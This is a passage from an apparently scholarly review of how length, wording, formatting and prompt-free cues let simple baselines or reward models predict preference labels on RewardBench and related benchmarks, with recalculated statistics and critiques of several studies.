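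Length cues can also cancel out within a section, as with the refusals in Safety. A refusal is the rejected response in 250 of the section's 740 pairs, and a refusal or another safe answer is the chosen response in the rest. If the refusal or safe answer were always shorter, the longer response would be chosen in 33.8% of Safety pairs, but a rule that preferred longer or shorter responses depending on the subset would always be right. The observed 41.9% could therefore hide a much stronger length cue within the subsets.

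The second rule's 71.6% depends on directions taken from the test labels themselves. Cross-validation within RewardBench would probably choose the same directions, since even in Safety, where the lean is weakest, the 95% interval (38.4% to 45.5%) stays below 50%. But a direction learned from other data could easily be wrong. In the reward model training data that *RRM* (2024) examined, the chosen response was the longer one in around 60% of pairs. A rule learned from that data would always pick the longer response and score 42.9% on RewardBench.

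The second rule also requires each pair's section label. Code, mathematics and refusals are easy to recognise from the responses, but Chat and Chat Hard both consist largely of ordinary assistant answers. Without labels to separate these two sections, a rule that picked the longer response in both would average 61.4%, about ten points lower than the second rule.

The choice of weights matters less. If every pair counted equally, the two rules would score 37.1% and 69.8%.

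Ties are harder to check because Vu and colleagues don't report how they counted them. They are probably common in the coding pairs, where the two programs often differ by only one or two tokens and a bug can leave the length unchanged, for example by turning a plus sign into a minus. RewardBench's scoring counts every tie as a loss for a length rule. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) instead gives a reward model half credit when its two scores are equal. Suppose the 35.7% for coding treats ties as pairs where the longer response did not win, and a fifth of the coding pairs are ties. The second rule then drops to 69.1% if ties are losses and 70.4% with half credit. Even if the other 64.3% of coding pairs were all ties and counted as losses, it would still score 63.6%.

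A larger uncertainty is that published figures conflict on Chat Hard. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) reports that picking the shorter response is right 60% of the time on RewardBench overall and 90% of the time on Chat Hard. Vu and colleagues' percentages imply a similar overall figure, 57.1% with equal section weights or 62.9% with equal pair weights, but only 70.4% on Chat Hard. A different unit of length is unlikely to explain this 20-point gap. With 90% for Chat Hard, the second rule would average 76.5%, so the conclusion still holds, but establishing the exact score would require recounting the public dataset.

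### Words that accompany the length difference

Vu and colleagues also looked for words that were more common in either the chosen or the rejected responses. In Safety, "sorry" appeared nearly 23% more often in the chosen responses. In Math, "i", "can", "need", "to" and "find" appeared mostly in the rejected ones.

The math words seem to come from solutions that include a plan, as in "I need to find". Such solutions also tend to be longer, so a word classifier and a length rule may well pick the same pairs for the same reason. The "sorry" figure has the pooling problem again because it includes pairs in which the refusal is the wrong answer, and the difference is presumably larger in the subsets where refusing is right. Neither finding gives the share of pairs that a classifier could get right from these words. Measuring that share would require training and scoring a classifier.

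### Length figures in newer benchmarks

Several later benchmarks have a published length check, but it often compares only averages. *VideoRewardBench* (2025), a set of 1,563 pairs about videos, reports that chosen responses average 102.9 words and rejected ones 104.6, and cites this as a sign of minimal length bias. Length can still predict the chosen response when the averages are equal. If the chosen response is 10 words longer in four pairs and 40 words shorter in a fifth, the averages are identical, yet picking the longer response is right 80% of the time.

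The builders also plotted the length difference for each pair and found a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. This is better evidence, but they divided each difference by the length of the chosen response, which makes the scale asymmetric. A rejected response twice as long as the chosen one counts as +100%, while one half as long counts as −50%. The plot also pools ten source benchmarks, and the length bias could differ between them.

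*RAG-RewardBench* (2024), which tests judgements of answers based on retrieved documents, reports no significant length difference overall, but the differences within two of its sources point in opposite directions. In the pairs from ExpertQA, chosen responses have an average length of 423 and rejected ones 484. In the pairs from ASQA, the averages are 162 and 137. These groups have only 57 and 31 pairs, so the differences may partly be chance. The preference data in *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) also has an overall difference near zero, but the chosen responses for one group of imagined users, AI professors, are clearly longer.

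Chosen and rejected responses can also differ in how widely their lengths vary. In the creative-writing benchmark from *Beyond Correctness* (2025), the lengths of chosen responses vary more than those of rejected ones (the standard deviation in English is 37% larger) and have a longer upper tail. An exceptionally long response is therefore probably a chosen one, even if length is little help in predicting which response was chosen in a typical pair. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 pairs from this benchmark and describes them as length-matched. Those pairs may be well matched, but the difference in the full benchmark is a reason to check.

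RewardBench 2, the harder successor to RewardBench, also has length cues. Ravuru and Srivastava searched it for surface patterns and found that length and formatting on the rejected side dominated in the Focus subset. They also found a length cue with an odds ratio of 2.0 in the Ties subset, even though that subset was built to be label-neutral.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), an audit of training data, reports length in the most useful format. The chosen response is shorter, measured in characters, in 40.3% of a large pool of human preference pairs, with pairs of equal length included in the denominator. Filtering can easily change this share. It rose to 80.6% in a tenth of the pairs selected with TracIn, a method that estimates how much each training example influences a model, but was 39.9% in a random tenth. Benchmark builders who filter their pairs for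 quality or difficulty would therefore do well to recount each subset afterwards and to list longer, shorter and equal separately.

### Splitting the test by which response is longer

A length rule shows how well a benchmark can be answered from length alone. To test whether a trained reward model relies on length, one can measure its accuracy separately on pairs where the chosen response is longer and pairs where the rejected response is longer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as accuracy on the first group minus accuracy on the second. A model that always picked the longer response would score 100 points, and one that always picked the shorter would score −100.

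In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) used the split on a test set from HH-RLHF in which 58% of chosen responses were longer than the rejected ones. They trained ordinary reward models from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B and compared them with versions trained to depend less on length. All the reward models had access to the prompts.

| Reward model | All pairs (%) | Chosen longer (%) | Rejected longer (%) | Difference |
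|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ordinary | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 | 23.8 |
| Qwen, corrected | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 | 7.9 |
| Gemma, ordinary | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 | 33.2 |
| Gemma, corrected | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 | 2.7 |

The ordinary and corrected models have nearly the same overall accuracy, because a preference for length raises accuracy on the larger group and lowers it on the smaller one. If both groups had equal weight, the correction would add 0.9 points for Qwen and 3.5 for Gemma (calculated from the unrounded scores).

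Pairs with a shorter chosen response may simply be harder, so a difference between the groups doesn't by itself prove that the model relies on length. But difficulty alone should not push accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing, and the ordinary Gemma model scored 47.6% on roughly 2,100 pairs in which the rejected response was longer, with a 95% interval of about 45.5% to 49.8%. Length is the obvious candidate for the cause, because the correction removed the effect.

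To correct for length, Zhao and colleagues first train a reward model as usual, then train a small network to predict its scores from response length alone. Finally, they continue training the reward model on the preference pairs while penalising any correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions, alternating training between the two networks. The predicted score rises almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and sometimes dips. Subtracting a fixed amount per token, a common remedy, would therefore correct too little for short responses or too much for long ones.

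### Subtracting length from finished scores

Huang and colleagues removed the effect of length without retraining anything. They took the published RewardBench scores of 33 reward models and, for each model, estimated the typical score at every response length by a locally weighted regression, which fits a smooth curve by giving nearby points more weight. They then subtracted this typical score from the actual one. For a pair with reward gap $\Delta$ and responses of lengths $\ell_c$ (chosen) and $\ell_r$ (rejected), the new gap is

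$$\Delta_{\text{new}}=\Delta-\gamma\left[\hat r(\ell_c)-\hat r(\ell_r)\right]$$

where $\hat r(\ell)$ is the typical score at length $\ell$ and $\gamma$ is normally 1. Suppose a model gives a short chosen response 1.0 and a long rejected one 1.4, and typical scores at those lengths are 0.3 and 1.1. The original gap is −0.4, a loss. The new gap is −0.4 + 0.8 = 0.4, a win. The regression never uses the preference labels.

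The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02, and the average RewardBench score rose by about 2.9 points. It rose by 3.11 points when Huang and colleagues applied a fixed penalty per character before the regression. With that combination, four of the 33 models got worse, by about a point at most. On Chat Hard, models with a stronger preference for length gained more (correlation 0.76).

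These gains arise partly because the preferred response on RewardBench is more often the shorter one, whereas the method assumes that quality is unrelated to length on average. Removing a preference for long responses therefore raises accuracy more there than it would on a balanced test. Huang and colleagues found the highest average gain at $\gamma=1.4$, which overcorrects and leaves the models favouring short responses. The extra gain beyond $\gamma=1$ comes from matching the benchmark's bias toward short responses. On Zhao and colleagues' test set, which favours long responses, a different correction changed overall accuracy by only −0.4 and +0.9 points.

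Calibration does seem to help outside RewardBench. Huang and colleagues used calibrated scores to choose training pairs for a Llama 3 chatbot and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2. In that benchmark, GPT-4 compares the chatbot's answers with a fixed model's, and a regression adjusts for length. With one of the reward models, the adjusted win rate rose from 41.0% to 50.5%, while the average answer shrank from 2,438 to 1,858 characters.

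### When length is a fair cue

A longer answer may be better because it contains more of what the user needed. Discussing their own method, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the true correlation between length and preference may not be zero, since people often prefer thorough explanations with supporting evidence to brief, vague ones, and some users explicitly request long answers. In the data for *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), short texts are more common among the rejected responses. The paper argues that this doesn't necessarily indicate a bias toward verbosity, since a short response in long-form writing may well be incomplete.

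But the longer answers that raters prefer are not necessarily better. In the clinical comparisons of *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), winning responses were systematically longer, yet preference was negatively associated with the ratings that mattered for safety. Length was therefore a poor guide to what a patient would need in these comparisons, even though it helped predict the raters' choices.

Whether length is a fair cue often depends on the prompt. A request for an essay justifies a long answer and a request for one sentence does not, but a rule based only on length can't distinguish the two requests. The argument that detail is part of quality is therefore plausible for some of the 79.1% in RewardBench's Chat section, where the prompts are open-ended. It doesn't apply to Math, where the chosen response is meant to win because its solution is correct, even though it may also be short.

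## Testing wording and formatting

Two responses of equal length can differ in their opening words, their headings or how often they use "the". Ravuru and Srivastava tested such cues one at a time on *RewardBench 2*. Ma and colleagues, working with their own benchmark, trained classifiers that combine many of them.

### Cues written as executable rules

Ravuru and Srivastava use GPT-4o to propose the cues. It receives batches of 40 examples without their labels and suggests up to five surface patterns per batch, such as having more than 300 words. For each pattern, it also writes a line of Python that tests whether a text fits. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks each line against the examples, and GPT-4o rewrites those that don't match their descriptions. The program then drops near-duplicates. On MultiNLI, this process reduced 625 proposals to 172 working rules, and the proposing and checking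 cost less than $3.

Since GPT-4o never sees the labels, it can't tailor a rule to them. The program uses the labels only at the next stage, when it runs every rule on every response. On 70% of the responses, a rule has to pass Fisher's exact test with the false-discovery correction and have an odds ratio of at least 1.5. It then has to pass again on the other 30%. The program also discards any rule that covers more than 90% of the responses with a given label, because such a rule may define the label rather than just accompany it.

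The odds ratio is easiest to see from counts. In the Focus subset, each item has one on-topic answer and three answers to slightly different questions. The rule "more than 300 words" has an odds ratio of 6.39 there and points to the rejected responses. These counts fit that result:

| Length | Rejected | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| More than 300 words | 403 | 88 |
| 300 words or fewer | 43 | 60 |

Among the longer responses, the odds in favour of "rejected" are 403 to 88, or 4.58. Among the shorter ones they are 43 to 60, or 0.717. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 6.39, where 1 would mean no association. Precision is the share of responses satisfying the rule that have the predicted label, here 403 of 491, or 82%. Ravuru and Srivastava report the odds ratio and the precision but not the counts. The counts here are reconstructed by assuming that the held-out part was 30%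 of the subset's 1,980 responses and that a quarter of those were "chosen".

A precision of 82% is less impressive than it sounds. Three of every four responses in Focus are rejected, so answering "rejected" every time would be right 75% of the time. The odds ratio doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't show how many pairs the rule would get right either. If a share $c$ of the chosen responses and a share $r$ of the rejected ones satisfy a rule, and pairs in which both or neither do count as one half, then

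$$\text{pairwise accuracy}=\frac12+\frac{|c-r|}{2}$$

provided the rule is used in its better direction. For the 300-word rule, $c$ is 59% and $r$ is 90%, which gives about 65%. The last column below applies the same calculation to other rules. Those accuracies are estimates from the published odds ratios and precisions, not results that Ravuru and Srivastava report.

| Subset | Rules that passed | Example | Points to | Odds ratio | Precision (%) | Pairwise accuracy (%) |
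|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | more than 300 words | rejected | 6.39 | 82 | 65 |
| Focus | | "In summary," | rejected | 4.94 | 92 | 60 |
| Safety | 61 | prompt about personal information, refusal phrase in response | chosen | 161 | 100 | 58 |
| Safety | | "sorry", "apologies" | chosen | 25.5 | 89 | 53 |
| Safety | | "cannot", "can't", "unable" | chosen | 10.2 | 67 | 69 |
| Math | 4 | "let me help you solve this step by step" | chosen | 22.7 | 86 | 60 |
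| Factuality | 3 | markdown section headers | chosen | 2.83 | 47 | 53 |
| Ties | 195 | much longer than the prompt | rejected | 2.00 | 84 | not calculated |
| Precise IF | 0 | none | | | | |

The rules overlap heavily, so the number that passed is a poor measure of how strong the cues are. For example, Focus has one rule for more than 300 words and another for more than 350, and most of the leading Safety rules are versions of "the response refuses".

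### What the rules found in each subset

A large odds ratio can be misleading, as the Safety rules show. The rule with a ratio of 161 seems to cover only about 22 of the 135 held-out chosen responses. It covers no rejected responses, so its ratio would be infinite without a correction. Adding 0.5 to each count, a common correction, gives 161. The rule also requires the prompt, since it applies only when the prompt concerns personal information. Searching responses for "cannot", "can't" or "unable" doesn't require the prompt. This test has a far smaller odds ratio but gets more pairs right, because it covers about 45% of the chosen responses and 7% of the rejected ones.

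The rule for apologetic words covers even fewer responses, apparently nine, of which eight are chosen. That is surprising in a subset full of refusals, but the instructions to GPT-4o may explain it. They recommend finding whole words by splitting the text at spaces, which would miss "sorry" when a comma follows it, as in "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." A rule's code can therefore detect less than its description suggests.

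Refusal phrases are useful here because each Safety item in *RewardBench 2* compares one refusal with three responses that comply. These phrases may be more like "excellent" in a film review than "nobody" in an inference dataset. Ravuru and Srivastava applied their method to two sets of film reviews and found words of praise and blame with an average odds ratio of about 5. When they edited out such words but kept the sentiment, the classifier's predictions hardly changed, and none of the 13 rules they could test counted as a shortcut. They had expected this because reviewers use such words to express the sentiment that the label measures.

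In Focus, the ten leading rules all point to the rejected responses, and nine of them concern length or layout, such as more than three bullet points or at least three bold passages. A reward model with the usual bias toward long, heavily formatted answers would lose points here. Ravuru and Srivastava describe their results as recovering known biases of reward models, which is therefore misleading for Focus. Only a preference for shorter, plainer answers would help, and a classifier trained on Focus pairs could easily learn that preference.

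Even then, a guesser using the 300-word rule would be right only about 46% of the time, against 25% for pure guessing. This assumes that it picks at random among the responses of 300 words or fewer, or among all four if there are none, and that the lengths within an item are independent. The best reward model in *RewardBench 2* scores 98.4% on Focus. A classifier that combined many of the 163 rules would presumably do better than 46%, but nobody has reported training one.

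Ravuru and Srivastava write that the Math subset rewards a didactic opener over correctness. But only the chosen response in each Math item is correct, so the opener accompanies correctness and can't be winning at its expense. The useful cue seems to be a single stock sentence, "let me help you solve this step by step", rather than a didactic manner in general. The published figures are consistent with 12 chosen and 2 rejected responses containing that sentence, and 15 of each containing the phrase "step by step". Excluding the responses with the full sentence leaves 3 chosen and 13 rejected, which is slightly worse than the one in four expected by chance. The sentence may be a habit of one of the eight models that supplied the answers.

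Factuality has weaker cues. Markdown headers appear in only about 6% of the responses, so the rule based on them barely improves on guessing, even though 47% of the responses with headers are chosen. The other two rules predict which responses were rejected, one by counting common short words and the other by looking for adjectives such as "renowned" and "famous".

In Ties, where one prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, 84% of the responses much longer than their prompt are rejected, compared with about 72% of the others (calculated from the odds ratio). The length effect is therefore modest. Four of the eight rules that the study lists for Ties, including this length rule, cannot be applied without the prompt.

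Another Ties rule looks for the names of the Harry Potter houses and predicts that responses containing them were chosen. Ravuru and Srivastava call it topic-specific annotation noise, but the names are presumably correct answers to a question about the houses. A rule about one question could still replicate on held-out data because the program split the data by response, not by prompt, so answers to the same question could fall on both sides of the split. Passing the second test therefore shows that a cue holds for other responses, but not necessarily for new prompts. This matters most in Ties, which has only 102 prompts and many answers to each.

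In Precise IF, none of the 95 candidate rules passed. Each prompt adds a constraint, such as ending every sentence with an emoji, and all four responses come from the same model. A feature that makes a response right under one constraint is irrelevant under the next, so one would expect simple cues to fail. But the subset has only 160 prompts. If 20% of the rejected responses satisfied a rule, about 35% of the chosen ones would have to satisfy it for the rule to pass the first test (by a normal approximation). The tests could easily miss a single cue that gives 57% pairwise accuracy. Ravuru and Srivastava say that they can't distinguish a subset without surface cues from one whose cues their rules cannot express.

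They ran no reward model on any of these pairs, so whether reward models use the cues remains open.

### Style classifiers on personalized pairs

Ma and colleagues had a stronger reason than most to look for stylistic shortcuts, because they deliberately generated both responses in every pair. Their benchmark has 2,830 items, each based on a user's question and a list of points, called rubric aspects, that the user wanted an answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the chosen response with the list in view and the rejected one with instructions to avoid those points. Because the same model wrote both, a classifier can't succeed by recognising the author, but the two sets of instructions could still produce consistent differences in phrasing.

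They trained one logistic regression on function-word rates and another on their five surface measurements, using 80% of the users for training and the rest for testing.

| | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function words (%) | 65.0 | 64.5 | 61.4 |
| Five measurements (%) | 62.4 | 63.3 | 64.9 |
| Reward models, lowest and highest (%) | 48.5, 72.4 | 49.3, 75.9 | 51.5, 75.5 |
| Reward models below the better style classifier | 14 of 22 | 4 of 22 | 5 of 22 |

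Ma and colleagues concluded that style alone does not reliably separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones, and that the benchmark has no exploitable stylistic shortcut. The first claim is fair if it means that a style classifier makes many mistakes, but the second is hard to reconcile with the table. In Arts, a classifier that uses only the frequency of words like "the" and "of" in each response matches or beats most of the reward models. If the classifiers scored one response at a time, which the description suggests, their pairwise accuracies would be even higher.

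The scores are unlikely to be due to chance, although the test sets are small. Each is a fifth of its domain, or about 153, 198 and 215 pairs. At these sizes, the 95% interval for the lowest score, 61.4%, runs from about 55% to 68%, and the intervals for the other five scores also stay above 50%.

The comparison with reward models favours the style classifiers in one respect, because only they were trained on the benchmark's labels. Part of the 65% may also reflect what the responses recommend. An answer that advises someone to talk to their supervisor will probably use "you", "your" and "with" more than one that gives only technical details.

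Ma and colleagues also used only two restricted sets of features. They didn't combine the sets or train a bag-of-words model or an encoder on the text, so their figures are a lower limit on how well a full response-only baseline could predict preferences.

Their other evidence is overlap in wording. ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words two texts share, averages about 0.40 between the chosen and rejected responses, and they take this as a sign that the two are similar in style. But two answers to one question will share topic words whatever their style. The chosen responses also share 1.6 to 1.8 times as much wording with the rubric as the rejected ones do. This confirms the generation worked as intended, but it has little bearing on a classifier that never sees the rubric.

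### The paraphrase test

The best evidence for Ma and colleagues' position is an experiment on reward models. They had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rewrite every response with new vocabulary and sentence structure but the same meaning, then ran six reward models on the rewritten pairs. Accuracy changed by between −2.1 and +0.8 points, averaging −0.6. These six models probably don't rely on exact wording, because if they did, their accuracy should have fallen much further.

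The paraphrasing test doesn't rule out broader features of style. A paraphrase can keep the order of the points and roughly the same length, and a reward model could still use those. The obvious check would have been to run the style classifiers on the paraphrased pairs too. If their accuracy had dropped to 50% while the reward models' held steady, the case against style would be strong. Instead, the study reports that ROUGE-1 between the chosen and rejected responses fell from 0.404 to 0.344, and treats this as proof that paraphrasing erased the template. But a template common to both responses can't help anyone tell them apart, and a fall in their overlap doesn't show that the differences between them shrank.

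The numbers also have two problems. Ma and colleagues call the changes statistically flat because they are smaller than the margin of about 3 points on each accuracy within a domain. But the same pairs appear before and after paraphrasing, which makes a change easier to detect. If paraphrasing reversed the outcome of 15% of the 2,830 pairs, the standard error of the change would be about 0.7 points, and a fall of 2.1 points would be nearly three times that. The effect would still be small, but it might not be due to chance. More puzzlingly, the scores on the original responses don't match the main results. Skywork's 8B reward model averages 68.5% across the three domains in the main results but 62.0% in this test, an unexplained difference three times as large as the biggest change the test found.

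### What the reward models could have used instead

In Ma and colleagues' main test, reward models see the question but not the user's history, so the test works as a partial-input baseline for personalization. A better-than-chance score of 76% without any information about the user needs explaining, just as a high score without the prompt does. Ma and colleagues attribute it to overlap between what one user wants and what makes advice good in general. In their example, the user's list includes communication with a supervisor. The chosen response encourages a structured conversation and the rejected one turns to narrow technical content, so most people would prefer the chosen response without knowing who asked.

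This explanation is plausible, and the human ratings support it more than Ma and colleagues acknowledge. Annotators scored both kinds of response from 1 to 5 on factuality, relevance and helpfulness. The rejected responses did well, with averages from 4.30 to 4.72, but the chosen ones scored 0.27 to 0.67 points higher on every dimension in every domain. Ma and colleagues describe the two kinds as equivalent in general quality, but the ratings suggest that the chosen responses are slightly better answers for anyone, which is a difference a reward model is supposed to detect.

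When Gemini 3 Flash received the user's actual list, it picked the chosen response 97.8% to 99.1% of the time. The pairs therefore test personalization in the sense that the missing information is enough to decide nearly all of them. But a classifier that uses only style can still score ten points or more above chance.

### Where in the response the signal lies

Several of the cues in RewardBench 2 appear at the beginning of the response, including the apologies and the stock sentence in Math. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) studied how much of a response a reward model needs to learn from. They cut each training response in a Skywork preference dataset down to its opening part, trained a reward model based on the small language model Gemma 2B, and tested it on RewardBench. They kept the prompts, so their finding is about training data and is not a prompt-free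 baseline.

| Part of each training response kept | Overall (%) | Chat (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.85 | 80.7 | 70.4 |
| First 50% | 75.88 | 73.2 | 77.7 |
| First 40% | 76.35 | 70.4 | 81.0 |
| First 33% | 70.00 | 58.7 | 70.6 |
| First 25% | 69.92 | 59.8 | 74.5 |

Qi and colleagues conclude that the difference between good and bad responses is concentrated in the early tokens. But the model trained on the first 40% of each response lost about ten points in Chat and gained nearly eleven in Reasoning, while Chat Hard and Safety changed by about three points at most. It had therefore learned something different from the model trained on full responses, even though the overall scores make the second half of each response look worthless for training. The slight improvement at 40% also depends on how one weights the sections. A plain average of the four gives 75.9% for full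 responses, 75.7% for the first half and 75.2% for the first 40%.

A weaker preference for long answers would produce part of this pattern, because the longer response is usually the correct choice in RewardBench's Chat section and the wrong one in mathematics and coding. It can't explain all of it, because Chat Hard also favours shorter responses and accuracy there hardly changed.

The effect of cutting responses varied across other training sets. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback, a large collection of rated responses, scored 73.9% with full responses, 71.9% with the first 40% of each response, and 63.6% with the first quarter. One trained on a third dataset, from RLHFlow, improved from 66.0% to 72.2% with only the first half, then dropped to 55.6% with the first quarter. On UltraFeedback's own test pairs, average accuracy was 88.0% with full responses and 70.5% with the first tenth.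 Qi and colleagues also repeated the RewardBench experiment with training responses written by people and report the same tendency, so it isn't merely a result of how language models generate text.

A signal that appears early in a response can be substantive. In the example that Qi and colleagues use, the prompt asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. One response begins "9.9 is greater than 9.11" and the other begins with the reverse. The first sentence of each response shows whether its answer is correct, and it repeats enough of the question that a judge could pick the right response without seeing the prompt.

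The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the opening from the effect of length either, because cutting every response to the same percentage of its length leaves the longer response in each pair longer. To test the openings alone, an analyst could train a response-only baseline on the first 20 words of each response, excluding pairs in which either response has fewer than 20 words.

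## Removing or swapping the prompt in a trained reward model

Testers can also withhold the original prompt from a trained reward model. In a prompt ablation, they delete or shorten the prompt. In a prompt swap, they score the same responses under a prompt from another item. If the model still scores the chosen response higher, its preference on that pair didn't depend on the original prompt.

Removing or swapping the prompt tests one reward model, whereas a prompt-free baseline tests a set of pairs. The reward model may not use a cue that a trained classifier finds. It may also detect faults without the prompt that a classifier trained on a few hundred pairs would miss, because reward models are usually trained on far more pairs than any benchmark contains.

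A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret than no change. Reward models train on complete conversations, so their scores may become erratic simply because a response with no prompt is unlike anything in their training data. Even small format changes can have a large effect. In *Poolwise*, wrong prompts lowered one Skywork reward model's scores by an average of 3.16 standard deviations, but by only 0.51 without the special marker that ends the text. A tester who deletes the prompt should therefore leave the rest of the format intact, and should also try a neutral instruction such as "Please respond."

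### Splitting the reward gap in two

Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a publicly available reward model, on pairs from two of its training datasets. They replaced the prompts with randomly chosen ones and recomputed the reward gaps. The new gaps stayed centred on the original values, so the model's preference on these pairs came mostly from the responses.

A reward model that keeps the same preference when the prompt is swapped for a random one isn't necessarily making a mistake. A random prompt usually makes both responses irrelevant, and there may be no right answer about which irrelevant response is better. But the same insensitivity to the prompt would produce wrong preferences under a different prompt to which both responses are relevant.

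To measure how much of a gap comes from the responses, Mao and colleagues write it as a sum:

$$\Delta(x)=\Delta_{\text{related}}(x)+\Delta_{\text{free}}$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the reward gap under prompt $x$. The prompt-free part is the same under every prompt, and the prompt-related part can change. (Both are properties of one model's scores, unlike usable information, which measures what a whole family of models could extract from the responses.)

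Averaging each response's score over many prompts and subtracting that average can fail to separate out the prompt-free part. Bradley-Terry training only constrains the gap between scores for the same prompt, so scores under different prompts need not share a scale. Mao and colleagues give an example in which response A scores 1,000,000 under one prompt in a thousand and 0 under the rest, while response B scores 0 under that rare prompt and 1 under the others. A's average is 1,000 and B's is 0.999, yet B wins under 99.9% of prompts.

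They therefore convert each gap into a probability before averaging. The prompt-free part is the number that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma\big(\Delta(x)-\Delta_{\text{free}}\big)\big]=\frac12,\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where the average runs over the prompts that could plausibly have led to these two responses. After the subtraction, the model has no overall preference between the responses until it receives a particular prompt. Mao and colleagues derive this condition from information theory, by requiring that preferences based on the prompt-related part carry no information about the preferences the model would have without the prompt.

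The left-hand side falls steadily as $\Delta_{\text{free}}$ rises, so a binary search finds the solution without training another model. Suppose the gap is 4 under the original prompt and 1 under each of two others, and all three prompts are equally plausible. If scores lie between −5 and 5, $\Delta_{\text{free}}$ must lie between −10 and 10, so the first midpoint is 0. The average probability there is 0.81, which is above one half, so $\Delta_{\text{free}}$ must be larger. The next midpoint, 5, gives 0.10, which is too low. After that, 2.5 gives 0.39 and 1.25 gives 0.61, and the search converges to 1.84. The prompt-related part of the gap is then 2.16 under the original prompt and −0.84 under each of the other two.

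The size of the prompt-free part depends heavily on which prompts count as plausible. If researchers have the language model that wrote the responses, they can weight each prompt by the probability that the model would produce both responses to it. For other data, Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among the sampled alternatives. In the example, raising the original prompt's weight from one third to 90% increases the prompt-free part from 1.84 to 3.80, although the reward model's scores stay the same. At 100%, the whole gap counts as prompt-free. Mao and colleagues call this a pessimistic estimate because there is no other prompt to confirm that the preference depends on the prompt.

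Exact weights may not avoid the problem. A long answer about tax law is much more probable under its own prompt than under a random one, so its own prompt would receive nearly all the weight. The method would classify almost the entire gap as prompt-free even if the model used the prompt carefully. The split is most informative for short or general responses that could answer several prompts.

### Training on pairs with small prompt-free gaps

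Mao and colleagues use the split to choose training data. At each step, they compute the prompt-free gap of the sampled pairs, update the reward model on pairs where the gap is small, and put most of the others back for later. They don't use the prompt-related part as a score because, they say, real reward models may not split exactly into a sum.

They tested the method on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and two altered versions of SHP, a collection of preferences from Reddit. One version was the length-biased set, in which 80% of the chosen responses were longer. For the other, they took half of the SHP pairs and added a copy of each with the labels reversed. They also added a length request to the copy's prompt, asking for a response "as short as possible" if the originally chosen response was longer, and as long as possible otherwise. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, averaged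 over three training runs.

| Training data and method | Chat (%) | Chat Hard (%) | Safety (%) | Reasoning (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-biased, ordinary training | 78.0 | 29.8 | 36.4 | 58.2 | 50.6 |
| Length-biased, small gaps first | 86.8 | 31.1 | 45.1 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| Original pairs only, ordinary training | 84.9 | 31.3 | 42.8 | 49.0 | 52.0 |
| Reversed copies added, ordinary training | 80.7 | 28.5 | 40.2 | 36.5 | 46.4 |
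| Reversed copies added, small gaps first | 84.3 | 30.9 | 43.2 | 46.7 | 51.6 |

On the length-biased data, choosing pairs with small gaps reduced the model's preference for longer responses, but that can't account for the whole improvement. The longer response is the chosen one in 79% of RewardBench's Chat pairs, so a weaker preference for length should have lowered the model's accuracy there, but it rose by 8.8 points.

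The reversed copies lowered the average from 52.0% to 46.4% under ordinary training. In principle they should have forced the model to use the prompt, but the added sentence and the two lengths are enough to label every copy. That pattern is much easier to learn than the reasons Reddit users preferred the original answer. Mao and colleagues found that the model's prompt-free part came to favour the responses that people had originally rejected. Showing the same responses under two prompts is a demanding test of whether a model uses the prompt, but adding such pairs to the training data did not make this model use it well.

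All five averages are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so these small models are useful mainly as illustrations. The method also helped at a more realistic scale, raising the RewardBench average from 72% to 82% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 300,000 ordinary preference pairs.

### Missing questions and mismatched questions

Mathematics gives a clearer test, because each solution is either right or wrong. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measures how changing the inputs of four mathematics reward models affects best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N solutions to a problem and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with N = 8, averaged over four test sets. "No selection" is the language model's accuracy without a reward model.

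| Reward model | No selection | Full input | Question deleted | Questions shuffled | Second half of solution deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 | 64.2 |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.4 | 64.3 |
| Llama 8B, trained on final answers | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 32.6 |
| Llama 8B, trained on steps | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 | 29.7 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that deleting the question has little effect. The Skywork results are weak evidence for this because, even with the full input, those models improved on no selection by only about two points, so they had little improvement to lose. The Llama results are more informative. Without the question, those models lost 29% and 23% of their improvement over no selection (calculated from the published averages). That is a real loss, but they kept most of the improvement using the solutions alone.

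Shuffling the questions, so that each solution appeared with a question from another problem, removed the Llama models' entire benefit. Xu and colleagues describe shuffling as the most damaging change for the Skywork models too, but deleting the second half of the solution harmed those models at least as much.

Deleting and shuffling prompts give different results because a solution often contains much of its question. For example, a reader who sees only the solution "3 boxes of 12 pencils make 36, and losing 5 leaves 31" can check the arithmetic and guess the problem. A reward model can do the same when the question is missing, though it can't check whether the problem had three boxes.

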